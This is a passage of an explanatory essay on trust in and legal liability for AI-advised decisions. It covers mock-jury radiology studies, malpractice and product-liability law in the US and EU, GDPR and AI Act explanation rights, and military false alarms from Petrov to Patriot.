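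Making the AI's help visible may not protect her either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human counsellor. In some versions the counsellor missed that a course was invalid. Either the counsellor, after checking a rule book, or an AI assistant always caught the mistake before the schedule was final.

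Without AI, the mistake reduced average trust in the counsellor from 85 to 64 out of 100. When the counsellor asked the AI to check the choice and it found the mistake, trust in the counsellor was 67, compared with 83 when there was no mistake. The two declines did not differ statistically significantly. Participants also didn't trust the AI more after it had caught an error. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people continue to hold the human expert responsible, but they acknowledge that they measured trust, not blame. Their AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show who loses trust when a professional follows an AI into a mistake.

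### The scan that the AI had flagged

The most direct evidence about overriding AI comes from mock juries, in which volunteers read about an invented lawsuit and say which side should win. Michael Bernstein and colleagues used this method in the 2025 *NEJM AI* study behind the warning that doctors who disagree with AI could lose lawsuits. They recruited 1,334 adults in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

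Participants considered two legal cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether an AI system had found the problem or missed it too. Bettelheim reports that when the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Participants were less likely to side with the plaintiff when the AI had also missed the problem.

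Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it "with no AI in the first place". A hospital that buys an AI system could therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk even if the system helps them miss fewer cancers, because their remaining mistakes would be harder to defend.

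An older experiment also suggests that following AI is legally safer for doctors. Many legal scholars feared that the risk of being sued would discourage doctors from using AI, and Tobia and colleagues tested this in 2021. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports their conclusion that the jury pool's view of AI in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the patient, was "surprisingly favorable". This fits Bernstein's results, since jurors who think well of AI may be more forgiving of a doctor who used it than of one who ignored it.

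### The override or the mistake

In both of Bernstein's cases, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. The experiment therefore shows how jurors react when a radiologist wrongly overrides the AI, but not whether they would punish her for correctly overriding it. Real juries rarely face that question, because a patient whose doctor correctly dismissed a false alarm has no injury to sue over.

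In the charity experiment, participants could also punish people who had been generous. They spent half a point more punishing generous people who had ignored advice to be selfish than those who had followed good advice. For selfish people, the difference between ignoring and following advice was 1.8 points. So people may slightly dislike the rejection of advice in itself, but they react much more strongly when the person who rejected it also did something wrong. The half-point difference is weak evidence about how a jury would treat a doctor, because it's odd that anyone paid to punish generosity.

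Jurors may also have reasons for their verdict that are unrelated to disobeying a machine. A bleed that the AI found was presumably visible on the scan, while one that the AI also missed may have been very hard to see. The alarm also gave the radiologist a specific reason to look again. A juror could therefore reasonably conclude that the radiologist who disagreed with the AI had been less careful.

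However, hindsight makes this inference too easy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI system's mark on the image also points out the abnormality. The jurors know that this mark was correct, but the radiologist may have seen dozens of similar marks that week that were wrong.

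A follow-up study in 2026 suggests that jurors do consider how careful the doctor was. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the study used the same hypothetical case as before. In that case, according to the managed healthcare news site AJMC (2026), the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and a drug given for a suspected stroke made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often when the workflow included two readings of the scan rather than one.

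In both versions, the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants were reacting to more than the disagreement or the outcome. They seem to have given credit for the second reading, although it didn't help the patient. A hospital could act on this finding by giving doctors time to look again, but it could also misuse it by adding a quick second reading mainly to impress a jury.

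### What an error rate tells a juror

Bettelheim reports that participants in the 2025 experiment were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. One such error rate is the false discovery rate, the share of the system's alarms that are false. It can be high even for a good system if the condition is rare.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans show a brain bleed. The AI finds 90 of them, but also raises an alarm on 5% of the 9,900 scans without one, which makes 495 false alarms. It has then raised 585 alarms, and

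false discovery rate = 495 / 585 ≈ 85%.

Jurors who hear only that the system finds 90% of bleeds will probably think that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. If they also hear that 85% of its alarms are false, they will understand that dismissing alarms is an ordinary part of the radiologist's job. Without the false-alarm figure, jurors have to rely on their own impression of how accurate AI is, and Bettelheim describes a widespread assumption that it is never wrong.

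But the error rate could also lead jurors to excuse too much. A radiologist who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 85% of the time, so the rate can't show whether this radiologist had a good reason to dismiss this alarm. Jurors also need to know what she checked. The flood official could tell them what she had checked, but she couldn't give them a useful error rate, because twenty floods are too few to estimate one reliably.

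### Following advice that one doubts

If people punish a mistaken override more than a mistake made on the AI's advice, a professional can protect herself by following advice she thinks is probably wrong. The earlier calculation about blame assumed the opposite, that the official expected more blame for trusting the machine. Which assumption applies depends on what her forum thinks of AI, and she may guess wrong about that.

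Radiologists usually have a cautious way to follow an alarm, which is to order another scan. Count a missed bleed as 100 units of harm to the patient, and the cost, delay and radiation of another scan as 4 units. These figures are invented. Another scan is worthwhile for the patient if the chance that the alarm is right is above 4%. If the radiologist also fears a lawsuit over a missed bleed as much as 100 units of harm, she will order the scan whenever the chance is above

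4 / (100 + 100) = 2%.

When the chance is between 2% and 4%, she orders scans that protect her but on average leave patients worse off. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which can raise costs and make patients anxious.

*Radiologist burnout*, a review article, cites a survey by the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In another survey, by the European Society of Radiology, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured shared responsibility with the manufacturer. According to the review, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on their stored images. A patient's lawyer could then find every alarm that the radiologist dismissed. The record would help the radiologist only if it also showed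 why she dismissed the alarms or how many of them were false.

Following doubtful advice can do much more harm when there is no equivalent of another scan. Suppose the flood official knows that the bridge is closed and thinks there is a 60% chance that the advisor missed the closure. With the invented figures used earlier, she should expect 30.4 deaths if she orders an evacuation (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 44) and 28 if residents stay on upper floors, so she should override the recommendation. But if she does and the flood kills people in their homes, the inquiry will learn that the advisor had told her to evacuate. If she expects much less blame for deaths on the road because she was following the advisor, she can protect herself by sending people towards the bridge.

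Employers keep professionals in the process for their independent judgement, and those who act this way stop providing it. The authority may not notice, because its records would show officials agreeing with nearly every recommendation, and it could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the recommendations are good. To detect the problem, it would have to ask officials to record their doubts even when they follow the advice, and assure them that honest doubts will not count against them later.

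### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Mock jurors typically read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. These differences could change these results.

The percentages are also shares of individual participants, not of cases the patient would win. Suppose a jury of twelve adopted its majority view. If each juror independently had a 60% chance of favouring the patient, about 67% of juries would have a majority for the patient. If each had a 72.9% chance, as in the brain bleed case, about 92% would. A difference of about 13 percentage points between individuals would then become one of about 25 points between verdicts. However, many juries need more than a bare majority, and jurors who hear the same witnesses do not form their views independently, so the true effect could be larger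 or smaller.

In a real trial, the patient's lawyer would emphasise that the AI found the bleed, and the doctor's lawyer would try to tell the jury how often the AI raised false alarms. The participants behind the 72.9% figure were not told this, so the figure may overstate the legal risk for a doctor whose lawyer can obtain the error rate. It may be more accurate when the hospital or vendor never measured that rate.

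Most of these studies also describe cases in which the AI was right and the person was wrong. The follow-up with two readings, for example, did not test a case in which the AI missed the bleed, so it cannot show whether a second reading would help a doctor who had accepted a false all-clear. The studies of radiologists also do not test a case in which a doctor performed a harmful operation because of a false alarm. Jurors might be much less forgiving if the plaintiff had been healthy before the doctor took the AI's advice.

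Many malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Lawyers on both sides have to estimate what a jury would do, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents to guide them. Mock-jury results could therefore affect real payments even if they predict verdicts badly. An insurer that believes jurors punish doctors for overriding an AI may settle such cases for more and advise the doctors it covers to follow the AI.

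## Who is legally liable, and what explanation the law requires

A patient who wants compensation has to prove a case against a particular defendant. Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with chest pain. The hospital's AI recommends treating him for a blood clot in the lung and gives no reasons. The doctor agrees and prescribes a blood thinner. He actually has a tear in his aorta, the main artery from the heart, and the drug makes the bleeding much worse. He survives with a permanent disability, and he could sue the doctor, the hospital or the AI's developer.

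### The doctor

To win a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient must prove that her care fell below that of a reasonably competent doctor and that better care would have prevented his injury. Other doctors give evidence about what competent care involves. For example, a sharp difference in blood pressure between the two arms is a recognised sign of a torn aorta. If the doctor never measured blood pressure in both arms, the patient may be able to prove his case without knowing anything about the AI.

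His case is weaker if she examined him properly, the signs fitted either condition and she chose between them because of the recommendation. The court would then have to decide whether a competent doctor follows unexplained advice from a system with a good record, and the profession hasn't settled that question. English courts usually accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, but since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) they can reject one that has no logical basis. The doctor could reply, as London would, that the system's record is a logical basis.

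Even if the court decides that the doctor should have questioned the AI's advice, the patient must prove that questioning it would have helped. This is harder if the AI could not show the reasons for its advice, because the doctor might have questioned it and found nothing wrong. If the screen had shown that the AI was using last year's scan, the patient could argue that any competent doctor would have noticed. The missing explanation therefore makes the doctor harder to sue, even though it also made her mistake more likely.

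### The hospital

Under vicarious liability, the hospital may have to pay for the doctor's negligence because it employs her. If she was not negligent, this rule does not make the hospital liable for the AI advisor's error, because the law treats the advisor as a tool. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, which can defeat a vicarious liability claim even when the doctor was negligent.

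One American court has come closer to treating software as if it did a person's job. The Decision Lab's *Aligning AI Deployment With Human Accountability* describes a July 2024 ruling that let major claims proceed in a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The judge reasoned that Workday's tools acted as an agent for employers by performing part of their hiring. That theory helps people sue a vendor under discrimination law, but it doesn't make a hospital vicariously liable for its software's mistakes.

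But the hospital may itself have been negligent. It might have bought the advisor without checking how well it worked, or ignored reports of earlier errors. The patient can prove such failings without knowing why the advisor made this recommendation, but he must also show that they caused his injury. If the hospital never tested the advisor, he must show that a test would have revealed this kind of error and that the hospital would have acted on it. Records of five earlier patients whose torn aortas the advisor missed would help him a great deal.

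### The developer

In the United States, a patient who sues a manufacturer usually argues that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. Many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That is difficult if nobody can tell which part of the design produced the recommendation.

The claim about warnings may fail because, under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A warning in the manual that the advisor may miss torn aortas could therefore protect the developer, even though the patient never saw it. The rule is based on the assumption that the doctor can use the warning to protect the patient. That is doubtful if the warning applies to every recommendation and doesn't indicate which ones are wrong.

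Federal approval can also block a claim. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the state-law claims against the maker of a cochlear implant because federal device law overrode them, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025). The implant did not involve AI, but patients injured by AI devices could face the same problem. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*, a commentary on the same case, points out that patients must identify a specific departure from what the regulator approved, even though they cannot yet see the confidential approval documents.

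This obstacle applies mainly to devices that went through premarket approval, the most demanding review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices do not go through this review. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, explains that their makers instead rely on similarity to devices the FDA has already authorised. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this easier route did not bar a claim of negligent design.

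### Easier proof in Europe

A patient in Europe may have a better claim against the developer under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Software counts as a product, so a company that develops an AI advisor is a manufacturer. The patient has to prove that the advisor was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

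A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong recommendation does not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to a diagnostic system that never errs. The advisor may miss 3% of torn aortas, fewer than doctors do, and the man may have been unlucky. Or it may have read another patient's scan, which would plainly be a defect. If the recommendation came without reasons, he cannot tell which happened.

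The directive gives him a way to find out, or to win without finding out.

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
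4. If the developer discloses it but the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that he shows they are likely.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

How much the fourth step helps a claimant depends on what "likely" means and on what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. In Ireland, a claimant normally has to show only that something is more likely than not. If "likely" also means more likely than not, the presumption adds almost nothing there. It could help much more in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a disputed fact is true.

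The doctor's part in the decision does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a defect and the doctor's mistake together caused the injury, the patient can recover the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover some of it from the doctor or the hospital under national law. The developer also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, so the indemnity clauses that the American Medical Association criticises could only change who pays in the end.

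A developer may escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A defect in an opaque model can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it. The defence should therefore fail if ordinary tests on patients with torn aortas would have shown that the advisor often missed the tears.

The developer might also argue that it supplied only information, which the doctor was free to ignore. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. The developer's argument would probably still fail, because an AI advisor's purpose is to produce recommendations, whereas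 a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote. Courts have yet to decide the point under the new directive.

### Blaming the AI

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

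The proposal would have done little for the man with the torn aorta. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then acted on it, because the harm could be traced back to that person. The man already knows that the doctor prescribed the drug. His difficulty is that he doesn't know whether she was wrong to follow the AI's advice.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so they can't use the responsibility gap as a defence. But the law doesn't make anybody liable. The patient still has to prove every part of the claim, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame one another.

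AB 316 matters most when an AI agent acts without human approval. When an AI only advises a doctor, the developer can more naturally argue that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure in both arms, and the law still allows that defence.

### The TruDi lawsuits

In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, operated on Erin Ralph's sinuses using TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, which sold TruDi, had announced the addition of machine learning the year before. Ralph had a stroke after the operation. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a blood clot. Acclarent denies her allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to any alleged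 injury.

Before she sued Acclarent, Ralph wanted to know whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the device. She had obtained evidence from the surgeon and the monitoring company, but her lawyer said it was inconclusive. She therefore asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions and produce documents, and the trial judge agreed.

An appeal court reversed that decision on 7 June 2024. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. Ralph said she had two weeks left to sue. The rule behind the decision is sensible, because without it companies would have to open their files to anyone considering a claim. But a patient may have to start an expensive lawsuit to find out whether she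 has grounds for one. The European directive would not have solved this, because its disclosure rules also apply only once a claim is before a court.

Simple arithmetic shows why access to evidence matters so much when several parties could be at fault. This example uses invented probabilities and assumes that exactly one of three failures caused the injury to the man with the torn aorta.

| Possible cause | At first | After the hospital's records clear it |
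|---|---:|---:|
| The doctor examined him carelessly | 40% | 53% |
| The hospital gave the advisor an old test result | 25% | 0% |
| The developer's software was defective | 35% | 47% |

If the patient has to show that a particular cause is more likely than not, he at first loses against the doctor, the hospital and the developer, even though one of them certainly injured him. When the hospital discloses its records and clears itself, the probability that the doctor was at fault rises above half, although nobody has learned anything new about her. If the developer doesn't disclose its files, she may lose a case that she would have won with them.

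Some courts have relaxed the rule that an injured person must prove who caused the harm. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. California's highest court required the people who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. A court that extended this approach to AI developers would give them a strong reason to keep usable records.

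A second TruDi patient, Donna Fernihough, had a stroke after the same surgeon operated on her in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, but Acclarent denies the allegation. Reuters could not verify either patient's allegations. If internal documents confirmed such a goal, they would be useful evidence about the design even if nobody could reconstruct what the software did during her operation.

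A court can learn much less from the number of problem reports. Tuoi Tre News counts eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI to TruDi, and at least 100 in about four years afterwards, or about nine times as many per year. But if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. The FDA also warns that such reports can't establish causes and may count one incident more than once.

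The lawsuits are still disputes about evidence. On 21 September 2026, the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected Acclarent's petition about the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit. Asharq Al-Awsat, which reported the decision, stressed that it was not a finding against the company or proof that its technology had injured a patient.

### Whether a doctor made the decision

UnitedHealth, an American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that its subsidiary naviHealth uses in connection with nursing care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the program to deny them coverage. The company says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions.

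In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's own documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. A defendant in an AI case would normally want to point to the person who made the decision, but the plaintiffs here allege that no such person did.

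Evidence about how the staff worked may therefore be more useful than the program's code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce documents about its AI Review Board's oversight of the program and about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program.

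That division suits the contract claim. If managers disciplined staff for departing from the program's predictions, that would be strong evidence that doctors were not really deciding, whatever formula the program used. But a patient trying to prove that the predictions were medically unsound would need the material that UnitedHealth can withhold.

The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's rate of denying such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show that the program caused the increase or that the denials were wrong, and the court has not decided either question. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether the company could add a new defence.

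### When a score is already a decision

Some laws entitle people to reasons even if they have no injury to sue over. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

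The word "solely" seems to exclude every decision in which a system only advises, because a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice limited this exclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret, and it said that its customers made the decisions.

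The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would be unable to explain the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

A hospital resembles the bank if its staff almost always follow an outside company's triage score, but not if its doctors examine each patient and treat the score as one fact among many. The court set no percentage, and a rate of agreement would be an imperfect test anyway, because doctors who check every case carefully will still agree with a very accurate score nearly all the time. A regulator would also need to know what the doctors looked at and how long they took.

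In February 2025 the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claimed that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

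That example is a counterfactual explanation. A language model's written rationale seems less suitable. In the experiments with planted hints, many rationales left out what had changed the answer, and a rationale with that omission would not describe the principles actually applied. This is an inference from the judgment's wording, since the case did not concern language models.

### Duties under the AI Act

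The EU's AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, expressly covers systems that only advise. Most of its duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, deciding which calls they answer first, and triaging emergency patients.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
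|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks |
| 14 | Developer, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Make it possible for people to oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override it |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers with real authority, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when such a system helps to decide about them |
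| 86 | Deployer | Explain to an affected person, on request, what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision |

None of these duties clearly requires the developer to explain why the system made a particular recommendation. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". Article 14 comes closer because, as The Decision Lab notes, overseers must be able to interpret outputs before deciding whether to disregard or reverse them. A developer might argue that a confidence score and a list of known weaknesses are enough. A list of the facts the system used would help an ambulance dispatcher more, but the wording doesn't settle whether she is entitled to one.

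Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation, even when a human made the decision. It applies when a deployer takes a decision on the basis of a listed system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who waited three hours for an ambulance could ask what part the AI played and what the main reasons for the delay were. The dispatch service could answer without examining the model's internal workings. But if the dispatcher says she ignored the AI and relied on her own judgement, the service might deny that the right applies, and the person who waited would need the logs to challenge that denial.

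Many of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The delay applies to the chapter containing Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so on its wording it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026.

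It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying them. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which already exists. Even if that person is right, the deployer may have no logs to base an answer on, because its duty to keep them starts later.

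Some advisors will stay outside the duties even after 2027. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and only does, for example, a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. The developer makes this judgement itself and must document it, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A developer might describe a tool that summarises emergency calls as preparatory, but if the dispatcher reads only the summary, the tool may influence her as much as a recommendation would. The Act also doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

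### A secret score in an American sentence

The United States has no general equivalent of Articles 15 and 86. A Wisconsin judge considered Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin criticises, when sentencing him to six years in prison. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not examine how the tool had weighed the facts about him.

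Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his challenge. It observed that he could check the information behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers. It also rejected the challenge because the judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must warn judges about its secrecy and other limitations.

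European judges in the SCHUFA case asked how much the score influenced the outcome in practice. In *Loomis*, the court largely accepted the sentencing judge's account of his own reasoning. He may have been right, but someone who has seen a high-risk score cannot easily tell what they would have decided without it. Written warnings do not solve this problem, because a judge who reads that a score has limitations still doesn't know how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to learn how COMPAS worked.

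Loomis's right to check the inputs still had some value. If a clerk had recorded another man's conviction as his, he could have found the mistake without seeing the formula, but he could not have found an error in the calculation. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston took that problem more seriously when teachers challenged secret performance scores that could get them fired. He let their due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores. American law also requires reasons in some fields. Lenders, for instance, must give rejected applicants the specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

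### Decisions that the rules do not reach

In Europe, an affected person's right to demand reasons for an AI-advised decision depends on who made the decision and what kind of system gave the advice. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties are in force.

| Advised decision | Reasons under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank almost always follows an outside credit score | Yes, the score counts as a decision | Yes, as far as the GDPR does not already provide it |
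| A nurse weighs an AI triage score against her own examination | Probably not, because she decides | Yes, if the patient thinks the result harmed him |
| A doctor weighs the advice of an AI diagnostic device | Probably not, because she decides | No, unless Annex III lists that use |
| An official orders an evacuation on river data | No, because the system uses no personal data | Probably not, because Annex III does not mention evacuation |
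| A commander approves a strike that an AI recommended | No, because military activity is outside the law | No, because the Act excludes military systems |

The third row shows a gap in the AI Act. A diagnostic advisor is often classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act if a program gives him low priority in the emergency department, but not if one contributes to his misdiagnosis. He might still get reasons under national medical law or through a lawsuit.

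The residents in the flood official's case have even less to rely on. If her advisor also decided where ambulances should go, that function would be high-risk, but this would not entitle a resident to an explanation of the order to leave. Residents injured in the flood could sue the developer under the Product Liability Directive. A court deciding whether the advisor was defective would have to consider that its whole purpose was to prevent such harm and that it had failed to do so.

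A claim against the flood authority might depend on which mistake the official made. In English law, public bodies generally have no duty to protect people from a danger they did not create, but they must take care not to make it worse. If she carelessly followed the advisor and sent cars towards the closed bridge, the authority could be liable for the deaths on the road. If people died in their homes because she carelessly rejected good advice, their families might have no claim in negligence, unless the authority had taken responsibility for warning them. This would give an official who thought only about lawsuits a reason to do nothing.

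## Four military decisions made on a machine's word

European law on explanations excludes military systems, but soldiers were acting on unexplained warnings from machines long before doctors had AI advisors. In each of these four cases, two from history and two from 2026, a machine gave people false information about an attack or a target. The cases can show what the people involved would have needed to see to notice the error, but not how often people should trust such systems, because the machine was wrong every time.

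### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The word "launch" lit up in red, and the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. It did not show what in the satellites' signals had led to that rating. Specialists watching the satellites' pictures saw no missile, but poor light would have made one hard to see.

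A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed most of that time to decide how to respond. Petrov decided in about five minutes. He telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

He later gave several reasons. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. The number of missiles was better evidence. Suppose the alarm alone had left him thinking that an attack and a false alarm were equally likely. If one real attack in twenty would begin with only five missiles, and half of all false alarms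 would show so few, the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. These figures are invented, and 9% is still a frightening chance of nuclear war, but the calculation shows how much background knowledge can change what someone should conclude from a "highly reliable" warning.

Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. He believed rewarding him would have meant punishing the people who built the system. The reprimand came close to making him a moral crumple zone, even though he had judged the alarm correctly.

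Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who ask for a "human in the loop" have someone like Petrov in mind. He is an unusual model because he knew the system's weaknesses well. Much of the story also comes from his own recollections. He had no authority to launch anything, and if he had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors might still have judged it a false alarm.

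### Two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks approaching objects, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of the way it descended. The battery also sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading toward them, and fired.

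A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor contact with headquarters. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

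On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander told the crew to bring their launchers to "ready" but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. An explanation of why the system had reported a missile might have helped, but the crew more urgently needed to know that readying the launchers would make it fire.

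Patriot had a good record against the threat it was built for. In the same war, its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that Patriot radars had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Even a very rare error was therefore likely. Like the British inquiry, the board looked well beyond the soldiers at the controls, and it recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

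### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

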